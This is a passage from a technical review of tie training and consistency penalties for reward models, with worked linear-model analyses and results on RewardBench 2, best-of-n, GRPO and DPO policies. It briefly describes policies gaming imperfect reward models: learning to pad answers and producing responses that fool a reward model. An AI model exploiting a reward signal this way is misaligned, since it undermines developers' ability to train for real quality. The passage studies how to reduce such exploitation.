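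Any measure with a fixed threshold can miss a shrinking score scale. The Rao–Kupper classifier with θ = 3 calls a pair a tie when its scores differ by less than 0.85. At β = 0.1, adding ties to ordinary DPO raised the share of ties it recognized from 33% to 62%, and overall accuracy from 60% to 67%. Much of this gain probably came from the smaller scale, which brought more pairs, both tied and strict, inside the threshold. The share of strict pairs it recognized fell from 87% to 72%.

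The relative gap depends on the choice of strict pairs. If each pair contains an excellent response and a terrible one, almost any reward model will look consistent. Pairs sampled from the policy that the reward model will score give a harder and more relevant comparison.

### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 makes a similar comparison with correct and incorrect answers. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models, generated answers by varying the system prompt, and checked them manually. The score depends first on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and then on how the margin between correct and incorrect answers compares with the spread among the correct ones.

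Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red", "green" and "violet" scores of 5, 4.5 and 3, and gives the wrong answers "brown" and "pink" scores of 2 and 1. The model passes the first test because every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one. It fails the second because the worst correct answer leads the best wrong one by only 1 point, which is less than the 2-point spread among the correct answers. Halving all five scores changes neither result.

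Doing well on the rest of the benchmark didn't guarantee doing well here. These are some of the scores that Malik and colleagues published in 2025:

| Model | Average over six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 72.8 | 76.4 |

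The model with the best average scored more than 9 points below LMUnit on Ties. Two models with averages of 76.1 and 75.5 differed by 21 points on Ties.

The subset is too small and too narrow to be the only basis for tuning a constraint. With 102 prompts, the standard error is roughly 4 points, more than many changes in λ are likely to produce. The correct answers mostly differ in content, so the subset is a better test of arbitrary favorites than of a preference for length or formatting. A model can also score well without detecting small mistakes, because the wrong answers to such questions tend to be plainly wrong.

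### When the constraint hides real differences

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes the opposite failure in image classifiers, where networks are too insensitive to meaningful changes. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes the network's answer but not the true class, an invariance-based one changes the true class but not the network's answer.

Training a classifier to ignore changes that don't affect the correct label can make it ignore some that do. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) traces this problem to the assumption in robust training that every image within a fixed distance of the original has the same label. If that distance is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that ignores all changes of that size must get some digits wrong. Classifiers trained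 to be robust had high error when measured against the labels people gave the altered images.

For a reward model, the set of accepted rewrites replaces the fixed distance. If that set includes rewrites that break a proof or drop a dosage limit, a perfectly consistent model will give them the same scores as the originals, and a larger λ pushes the model closer to doing so.

Moya and colleagues calculate the effect, in linear models, of ties whose responses differ slightly in quality. If the average squared difference is τ² and a fraction ρ of the data is strict preferences, the ties add τ²(1 − ρ)/ρ to the second moments of the quality features. This acts like weight decay on the quality weights, and it grows without limit as ρ approaches zero. In their simulation with imperfect ties, the spurious weights still fell sharply and the quality weights moved toward their uncontaminated values.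 But those ties varied fifty times as much in spurious features as in quality, and with half the data as ties, the added term was only 0.1, compared with second moments of 1.

The case is less favorable when the false ties all hide the same kind of error. We can model this by adding correctness in small details, such as digits and doses, as a second quality feature in the running example of accuracy and length. Winners score 0.2 higher on this feature on average, its second moment is 1, and it is unrelated to the other two features. In one tie out of five, the responses differ by 1 on this feature.

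| Share of ties | Weight on accuracy | Weight on small details | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.133 |
| 10% | 0.342 | 0.391 | 0.116 |
| 30% | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.085 |
| 50% | 0.371 | 0.333 | 0.057 |
| 90% | 0.395 | 0.143 | 0.010 |

Raising ties from 0% to 50% reduces the weight on length slightly more than the weight on small details. Going from 50% to 90% reduces the weight on small details four times as much as the weight on length. At 90%, a wrong dose counts about a third as much as an equal shortfall in general accuracy. Overall accuracy might hardly change, since in most strict pairs the better response doesn't depend on a single digit.

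The evidence from trained reward models is less direct. The λ = 10 penalty lowered accuracy on unaltered RewardBench pairs by 2 to 6 points, which is consistent with a loss of sensitivity, but data augmentation with the same paraphrases also lowered accuracy somewhat. Wu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't measure sensitivity to changes in meaning, which they treat as a separate question from robustness.

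The 2020 classifier paper argues that data augmentation may help with both failures. The natural counterpart for reward models is to train on both ties and strict pairs that differ by one small error, so the data show which small changes matter.

### Experiments with the share of ties

With balanced labels, either the share of ties or λ can be used to set the total weight of the ties relative to the strict pairs, which is λ(1 − ρ)/ρ. This ratio is 0.43 with 30% ties at λ = 1, and also with 10% ties at λ = 3.9. However, the smaller set has fewer distinct ties, so it may cover fewer spurious features.

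The theory predicts diminishing returns from adding ties. When spurious features vary five times as much in the ties as in the strict pairs, Moya and colleagues' bound allows up to 64% of the original spurious weight to remain if 10% of the pairs are ties, 32% if 30% are, and 17% if 50% are.

Their experiment with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the hotel task showed a similar pattern. They kept 5,000 strict pairs and added ties until they made up half of the training set. Accuracy under reversed correlations rose from 64.1% without ties to 75.5% with 10% ties and 86.4% with 50%. About 550 ties therefore produced half of the total gain. The standard deviation across five random seeds also fell from 2.9 points to 0.9.

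This experiment can't show which share is best, because Moya and colleagues report only accuracy under reversed correlations. Ties should help most there, and any harm would appear in other tests. The total amount of training data also doubled over the course of the experiment.

A second experiment kept the share of ties fixed and mixed the informative and less informative hotel ties in different proportions.

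| Share of ties that are informative | Same correlations as in training | Reversed correlations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 76.9% |
| 10% | 90.8% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| All | 92.4% | 86.7% |

Making one in ten ties informative (3% of the training set) produced about half of the possible improvement. Accuracy on familiar data dipped and recovered without a clear trend.

Ties made up 30% of the training set in this second experiment, although the paper is inconsistent about the figure. In the discussion, Moya and colleagues give α = 0.3, but elsewhere α is the fraction of strict pairs, which would mean 70% ties. Their appendix twice lists the share of ties as 0.3, and the companion post also has 30%. Because this is a share of the whole training set, 5,000 strict pairs need about 2,140 ties, not 1,500. Moya and colleagues say they did not optimize the value, so it is a reasonable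 starting point but not a recommendation.

Their small neural network relied steadily less on spurious features as ties rose to half of the data. One of their measures, the average change in score when the spurious features flip, could have fallen simply because the scores shrank. The other measure, which rescaling can't affect, also fell. It is the difference in accuracy between pairs where the spurious features agree with quality and pairs where they conflict.

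The choice of ties can matter as much as their number. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural reward model on 500 ties with large score differences. It was about 7.5 points more accurate under reversed correlations than one trained on 500 random ties, and also beat one trained on 1,500 random ties. On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage narrowed as the selected set approached the full pool. Moya and colleagues leave how many ties to use as an open problem.

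There is less evidence on how to set the tie parameters. Chen and colleagues chose θ = 3 and ν = 2 by assuming that equally good responses tie half the time, and they expect tuning to improve their results. Liu, Ge and Zhu chose θ = 5 using held-out strict pairs, which don't test how a model treats ties.

### A tuning procedure

A developer can start with balanced labels at λ = 1 and train one reward model without ties and others with 10%, 30% and 50% ties. For a squared penalty, the developer can similarly measure G on a model trained without the penalty, then try several values of λG², each about three times the last.

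The first measurement is the relative gap on held-out ties, which should come from a different source than the training ties. If the training ties are paraphrases, for example, the held-out ties could be pairs that several annotators judged equal. Otherwise the model may only have learned to recognize the paraphraser's habits. As the constraint gets stronger, the relative gap will probably level off, and settings well beyond that point add risk for little benefit.

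The second measurement needs held-out pairs that differ by one small change in quality. The developer takes a good response and changes a digit, removes a "not" or deletes a safety limit, and a person confirms that the result is worse. The reward model should still rank the original higher about as often as the model trained without ties does. At an accuracy of 90%, 400 such pairs give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so detecting a drop of 2 points takes a larger set. Dividing the score lost through each error by the average score gap on strict pairs also helps, because the model can rank a controlled pair correctly and still penalize the error too little to outweigh a difference in length.

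These two checks should leave two or three candidate settings. The developer then uses each to select or train a policy, and has people, or a judge not used in training, compare the resulting answers. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the original preference data is a poor substitute for this comparison, as Crome's results showed. If two settings lead to equally good answers, the weaker constraint is safer because any false ties left in the training data will have done less damage.

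## Whether the resulting policies improve

Giving equivalent responses closer scores is worthwhile only if the policy then gives better answers. A change in the scores affects best-of-n and reinforcement learning differently, so the same reward model can help one and do little for the other.

### Best-of-n selection

Suppose a reward model's score is

r = a × quality + b × spurious feature

and that the two features vary independently among the samples for one prompt, each following a normal distribution with variance 1. On average, the quality of the highest-scoring sample then exceeds that of a typical sample by

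mₙ × a / √(a² + b²)

where mₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution (1.42 for n = 8 and 2.34 for n = 64). The fraction is the correlation between score and quality. The spurious feature rises by the same formula with b on top. These are the results for best-of-64:

| Weight on the spurious feature | Correlation of score with quality | Gain in quality | Rise in the spurious feature |
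|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 0 |
| b = a/2 | 0.89 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| b = a | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| b = 2a | 0.45 | 1.05 | 2.10 |

Halving b from a to a/2 raises the gain in quality by 26%. The improved reward model needs about 20 samples to match the old one's result with 64.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the ratio of b to a. If a strong penalty shrinks both by the same factor, best-of-n picks the same responses as before. If it shrinks a more than b, best-of-n can pick worse ones. Suppose false ties are common and training lowers a from 1 to 0.6 and b from 1 to 0.7. The score gap between equivalent responses falls by 30%, but the score's correlation with quality also falls, from 0.71 to 0.65.

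A good policy's samples differ less in quality, so the spurious weight matters relatively more. If the standard deviation of quality is half that of the spurious feature, lowering b from a to a/2 raises the gain by 58% instead of 26%. But the gain is smaller in absolute terms because quality varies less between samples. If all the samples are equally good, the only possible benefit of lowering b is less padding.

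The formula also assumes that the two features are unrelated. If the spurious feature tends to accompany lower quality, with a correlation of −c, the numerator becomes a − bc. Once bc exceeds a, drawing more samples makes the chosen response worse.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

The same fraction appears in reinforcement learning. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the normally distributed features above, this raises average quality by a/β and the average spurious feature by b/β, at a KL divergence of (a² + b²) / (2β²).

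At a fixed β, lowering b therefore reduces padding and leaves the policy closer to the original model, but it doesn't improve quality. If the developer then lowers β until the divergence returns to its earlier value, quality again rises in proportion to a / √(a² + b²). Shrinking a and b by the same factor reduces the gain at a fixed β, but lowering β by that factor restores it. Comparing two reward models at the same β can thus mislead in either direction, and comparing them at equal KL divergence is fairer.

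### When training rescales the scores within a group

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and scores them. It then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much the update raises or lowers the probability of that response.

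| Responses | Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four equally good | 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 1.00 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| Four equally good | 1, 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 |
| Three right, then one wrong | 1.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.45, 1.34, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Three right, then one wrong | 1.00, 1.01, 0.99, 0 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.55, −1.73 |

Making the gaps a hundred times smaller changes nothing in the first two rows. (Software usually adds a tiny constant to the divisor, but this matters only when the gaps are about as small as the constant.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, the size of the gap never matters, because dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the score difference.

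The last two rows show where smaller gaps do help. Training discourages one of the three right answers when the gaps among them are large, but when the gaps are small it encourages all three about equally and strongly discourages the wrong answer.

Groups without a wrong answer become common as the policy improves. At fifteen correct answers out of sixteen, as in the egg example, 77% of groups of four contain only correct ones. In these groups, the remaining score differences determine the whole update, and their direction matters more than their size. If longer answers usually score slightly higher, the updates add up and the policy learns to pad, whereas differences with no consistent direction mostly cancel out and add only noise. Tie training can therefore help in these groups too, provided that it removes any consistent direction and doesn't merely shrink the differences. A developer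 can check whether a length bias remains by measuring the correlation between score and length among equally good responses to the same prompt.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses the problem by splitting each score into true quality and random noise. When the true differences within a group are small, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the noise to the size of a real difference. In an experiment with a Bradley–Terry-style reward, leaving out the division improved win rates on two benchmarks of answer quality, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and made the answers more varied. The division had little effect when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

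In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a language model used as a recommendation system earns reward for listing items that people had named. Dividing by the standard deviation within each group can give an item named by one of 40 people the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with Llama-3.2-3B diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But the paper presents this as a worst case. A run with Qwen3.5-2B and a control on length trained normally, and scaling within groups improved the results at that size. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch is a compromise that keeps small gaps small while still putting the rewards on a common scale.

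### Low reward variance

If training doesn't rescale scores within groups, making the scores too similar can also slow training. Reward variance is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when reward variance is low, policy-gradient training is slow no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

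They tested the theory with Pythia-2.8B as the policy and another reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for true quality. Five ordinary reward models trained on ArmoRM's preferences ranked 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. They also built a sixth model that ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. True reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones.

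After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83 with Pythia-2.8B but 0.41 with Pythia-1B. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain better, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.89 respectively. The advantage of the less accurate reward models was also temporary. With enough training, true reward levelled off sooner with them and sometimes fell.

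Whether this counts against tie training, which deliberately reduces score differences, depends on the source of the lost variance. In the linear model above, the reward variance is a² + b². Lowering b from a to 0 halves the variance, but the gain in quality at a fixed β stays at a/β, and only the drift towards the spurious feature slows down.

Uniform shrinkage is also mostly harmless in the setup that Razin and colleagues used. They put every reward model on the same scale by subtracting a single mean and dividing by a single standard deviation, both computed over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so halving every score would have made no difference. To build the low-variance model, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on only half of the prompts. This left the policy almost nothing to learn from on those prompts, and rescaling all the scores together could not fix that.

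The result therefore applies to a tie loss that flattens scores much more on some kinds of prompts than on others. For example, false ties between correct and broken proofs could make all mathematical answers score about the same, while scores for chat keep their usual spread. With a single normalization for all prompts, the policy would then learn mainly from chat. A developer can detect this by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and comparing the spread of scores in each category before and after tie training. Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does not fix the problem, because it also multiplies the noise in the estimated gradient. Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends.

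Rescaling within groups makes training noisy instead of slow. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning for agents, reports that the normalized gradient's minimum noise level is inversely proportional to a prompt's reward variance. Prompts whose responses all score nearly the same still produce full-sized updates, but less reliable ones.

Best-of-n has neither problem. A perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there, no matter how small its score differences are. A strongly constrained reward model could therefore do well in best-of-n and still be a poor choice for reinforcement learning.

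### Policies selected with a consistency penalty

The best direct test of a paraphrase penalty comes from Wu and colleagues, who used their λ = 10 reward model in two ways. First, they sampled 64 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model for each of the 2,985 prompts in RewardBench and 3,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Second, they fine-tuned the same model on the top-scoring responses to UltraFeedback prompts, then sampled one answer to each RewardBench prompt.

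Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the answers. Policies trained with the penalized reward model gave better answers than those trained with the standard one in every setting, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Both kinds of policy also beat the original Llama 3 model, with win rates of 60–80%.

Language-model judges tend to favor longer answers, so Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on answers that differed by at most three tokens in length. With best-of-64, the penalized model won 58% of these comparisons on RewardBench and 57% on UltraFeedback. After fine-tuning, it won 52%. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so the standard error is 3 to 5 points. The best-of-64 results still favor the penalty, though not decisively, and the result after fine-tuning can't be distinguished from a draw.

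These results are encouraging given that the penalized model was less accurate than the standard one on unaltered RewardBench pairs. Overrating a response because of its wording matters more in best-of-64 selection than in ranking two given responses, and a reward model that is less sensitive to wording should do it less often.

However, the comparison doesn't show that the penalty itself caused the improvement, because the standard model wasn't trained on the paraphrases. Wu and colleagues also trained a data-augmentation model on the paraphrases, which might have led to better policies too, but they didn't report any policies based on it.

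The choice of judge is a smaller concern. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the answers, but it also wrote the paraphrases from which the penalized model learned which changes of wording to ignore. If Llama classifies rewordings as equivalent in unusual ways, this would affect both training and evaluation. A judge from another model family would have removed this doubt.

### Crome's policies

Srivastava and colleagues used the same best-of-n procedure with different models. Gemma-2-9B-IT generated responses to the RewardBench prompts, and GPT-4 compared the responses Crome chose with those chosen by an ordinary reward model trained on the original pairs.

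| n | Crome wins | Ordinary model wins | Ties | Crome's share of decided comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Crome's lead grows from 14 points at n = 4 to 23 at n = 32 because there are fewer ties. Its share of wins among comparisons that aren't ties hardly changes, so the larger lead doesn't show that Crome's advantage increases with optimization. Ties probably become rarer because two reward models are less likely to choose the same response out of 32 than out of four. If each tie counts as half a win, Crome's win rate at n = 32 is 61%, close to the 59% for the paraphrase penalty.

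Crome's results against RRM are almost identical to its results against the ordinary model, with 45.5% wins for Crome and 22.0% for RRM at n = 32. If RRM had chosen noticeably better responses than the ordinary model, Crome should have beaten it by less. So RRM's extra training pairs seem to have barely improved the chosen responses on these prompts, although they raised its average accuracy on RewardBench.

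All of these tests used pairwise preference models. To choose among n responses, Srivastava and colleagues put them in random order, compared the first two, then compared the winner with each remaining response in turn. A good response can therefore drop out after one wrong comparison. The results may not carry over exactly to the Bradley–Terry version of Crome, which beat RRM on RewardBench by a smaller margin.

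The safety benchmark WildGuardTest measures one aspect of true quality as selection gets stronger. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, as judged by a separate classifier.

| n | Ordinary model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome did best at every n, and its advantage over the ordinary model grew from 0.6 to 2.7 points. But safety got worse with all three reward models as n increased, and Crome slowed the decline by only about a quarter. In the linear model, this can happen when the score rewards something associated with lower quality. One likely cause here is that the score rewards detailed, cooperative answers, which are usually better but are worse when the request is harmful.

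Refusals of harmless prompts also fell as n grew, from 7.6% to 6.0% with Crome and from 7.4% to 5.8% with the ordinary model. Crome refused them slightly more often at every n, so a small part of its safety advantage may come from being more cautious overall.

Srivastava and colleagues report that Crome consistently outperforms both other reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as n varies. This is useful evidence because the problems have known answers, so the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

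None of these experiments isolates the effect of the ties. Crome also adds strict pairs, which could by themselves explain the better safety and mathematics results, and Srivastava and colleagues tested their version without ties only on reward-model benchmarks. In the linear model, Crome's strict pairs should raise a and its ties should lower b, but the policy results show only the combined effect.

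### RRM's policies, with and without ties

Liu and colleagues tested policies with and without the ties. For best-of-n, they used RRM and an ordinary reward model to choose among 8 or 64 responses. For DPO, Gemma-2-9B-it wrote five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. The reward model compared all ten pairs, and the best and worst responses formed a strict pair for training the policy.

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a language-model judge prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4's. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. ODIN is the earlier method that separates length from quality.

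| Policy | Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Ordinary | 36.9% | 50.1% | 3,072 |
| Best-of-8 | RRM | 47.7% | 53.2% | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 | Ordinary | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best-of-64 | RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO | Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
| DPO | ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO | RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
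| DPO | RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

RRM's advantage is large after correcting for length but much smaller before. With DPO, the raw win rate rose by only 2 points, while the answers became 29% shorter. Most of the measured improvement therefore comes from shorter answers that are equally well liked. This is a real improvement if length is a spurious feature, and it is the kind that tie training should produce.

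Increasing the number of samples from 8 to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 15 points with RRM and by less than 4 with the ordinary reward model. This matches the best-of-n formula, which predicts a larger gain from extra samples when the spurious weight is lower.

In the last two rows of the table, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 19.0 points over the ordinary model, and the version without ties raised it by 18.3. The ties added 0.7 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance because AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts.

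On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10, the ties made no clear difference either. The policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored 7.27, the RRM policy 8.31, and the policy from RRM without ties 8.44. With the ties, the score was slightly higher on the first turn (8.70 against 8.65) and lower on the second (7.87 against 8.21). The policy from ODIN, which targets only length, did as well as RRM's, scoring 8.39.

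RRM's strict pairs already weaken the link between length and winning, so the ties probably had little left to correct. The ties are also between off-topic answers, which a policy rarely produces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding such ties to strict pairs like RRM's helps little, but much weaker evidence about ties between two good answers to the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues also tested a single spurious feature. They put the words "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the winning responses in the training data, then trained an ordinary reward model and RRM on the altered data. Next they added the same words to a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of a policy's responses and had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64. A reward model that ignored the phrase would choose responses containing it about as often as they appeared. RRM chose them less often than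 the ordinary model did. This shows that changing the training data can reduce selection for a feature the developer never named, although the experiment again tests the strict pairs and ties together.

### Reinforcement learning and the missing comparison

A search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a reward model with a tie loss or paraphrase penalty, then compared it with a policy trained against the same reward model without one. The closest results come from related methods. Kim and colleagues' length-bias experiment used reinforcement learning and produced shorter, better answers, but excluded ties from training. Chen and colleagues' gains came from DPO, which has no separate reward model. The hotel experiments measured rankings rather than written answers.

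*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) searched for responses that fool a reward model and added them to its training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit and led to better policies after reinforcement learning. The paper also reports that RRM's method was effective, but describes it as comparing a prompt's responses with random responses from other prompts. That is the part of RRM that produces strict pairs. These results support the idea that a more robust reward model leads to a better policy, but the paper did not test ties.

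The policy experiments for the paraphrase penalty, Crome and RRM also lacked human judgments, relying instead on language-model judges, a safety classifier and the known answers to mathematics problems. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation might reveal more. Human evaluation is especially important for ties, because a judge that shares the reward model's preference for a feature would rate responses lower when that feature is removed.

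A fairly cheap experiment could separate the possible causes. A developer would train four reward models on the same strict pairs:

- one with nothing added
- one with paraphrases as ordinary extra examples
- one with the same paraphrases and a tie loss or penalty
- one with the same loss on random pairs of responses

The second model would show the effect of the extra data, and the fourth would show whether the loss helps merely by holding the scores down. Each reward model would then select the best of n responses for several values of n, and train policies by reinforcement learning to several levels of KL divergence. Using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality, as Razin and colleagues did, would make it practical to measure quality at every point. People would still need to judge a sample of the answers, because the stand-in may favor length or formatting. If tie training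 works as the theory predicts, the third model's policies should outperform those of the other three by a wider margin as optimization increases, and the margin should be largest on prompts where most of the policy's answers are already good.
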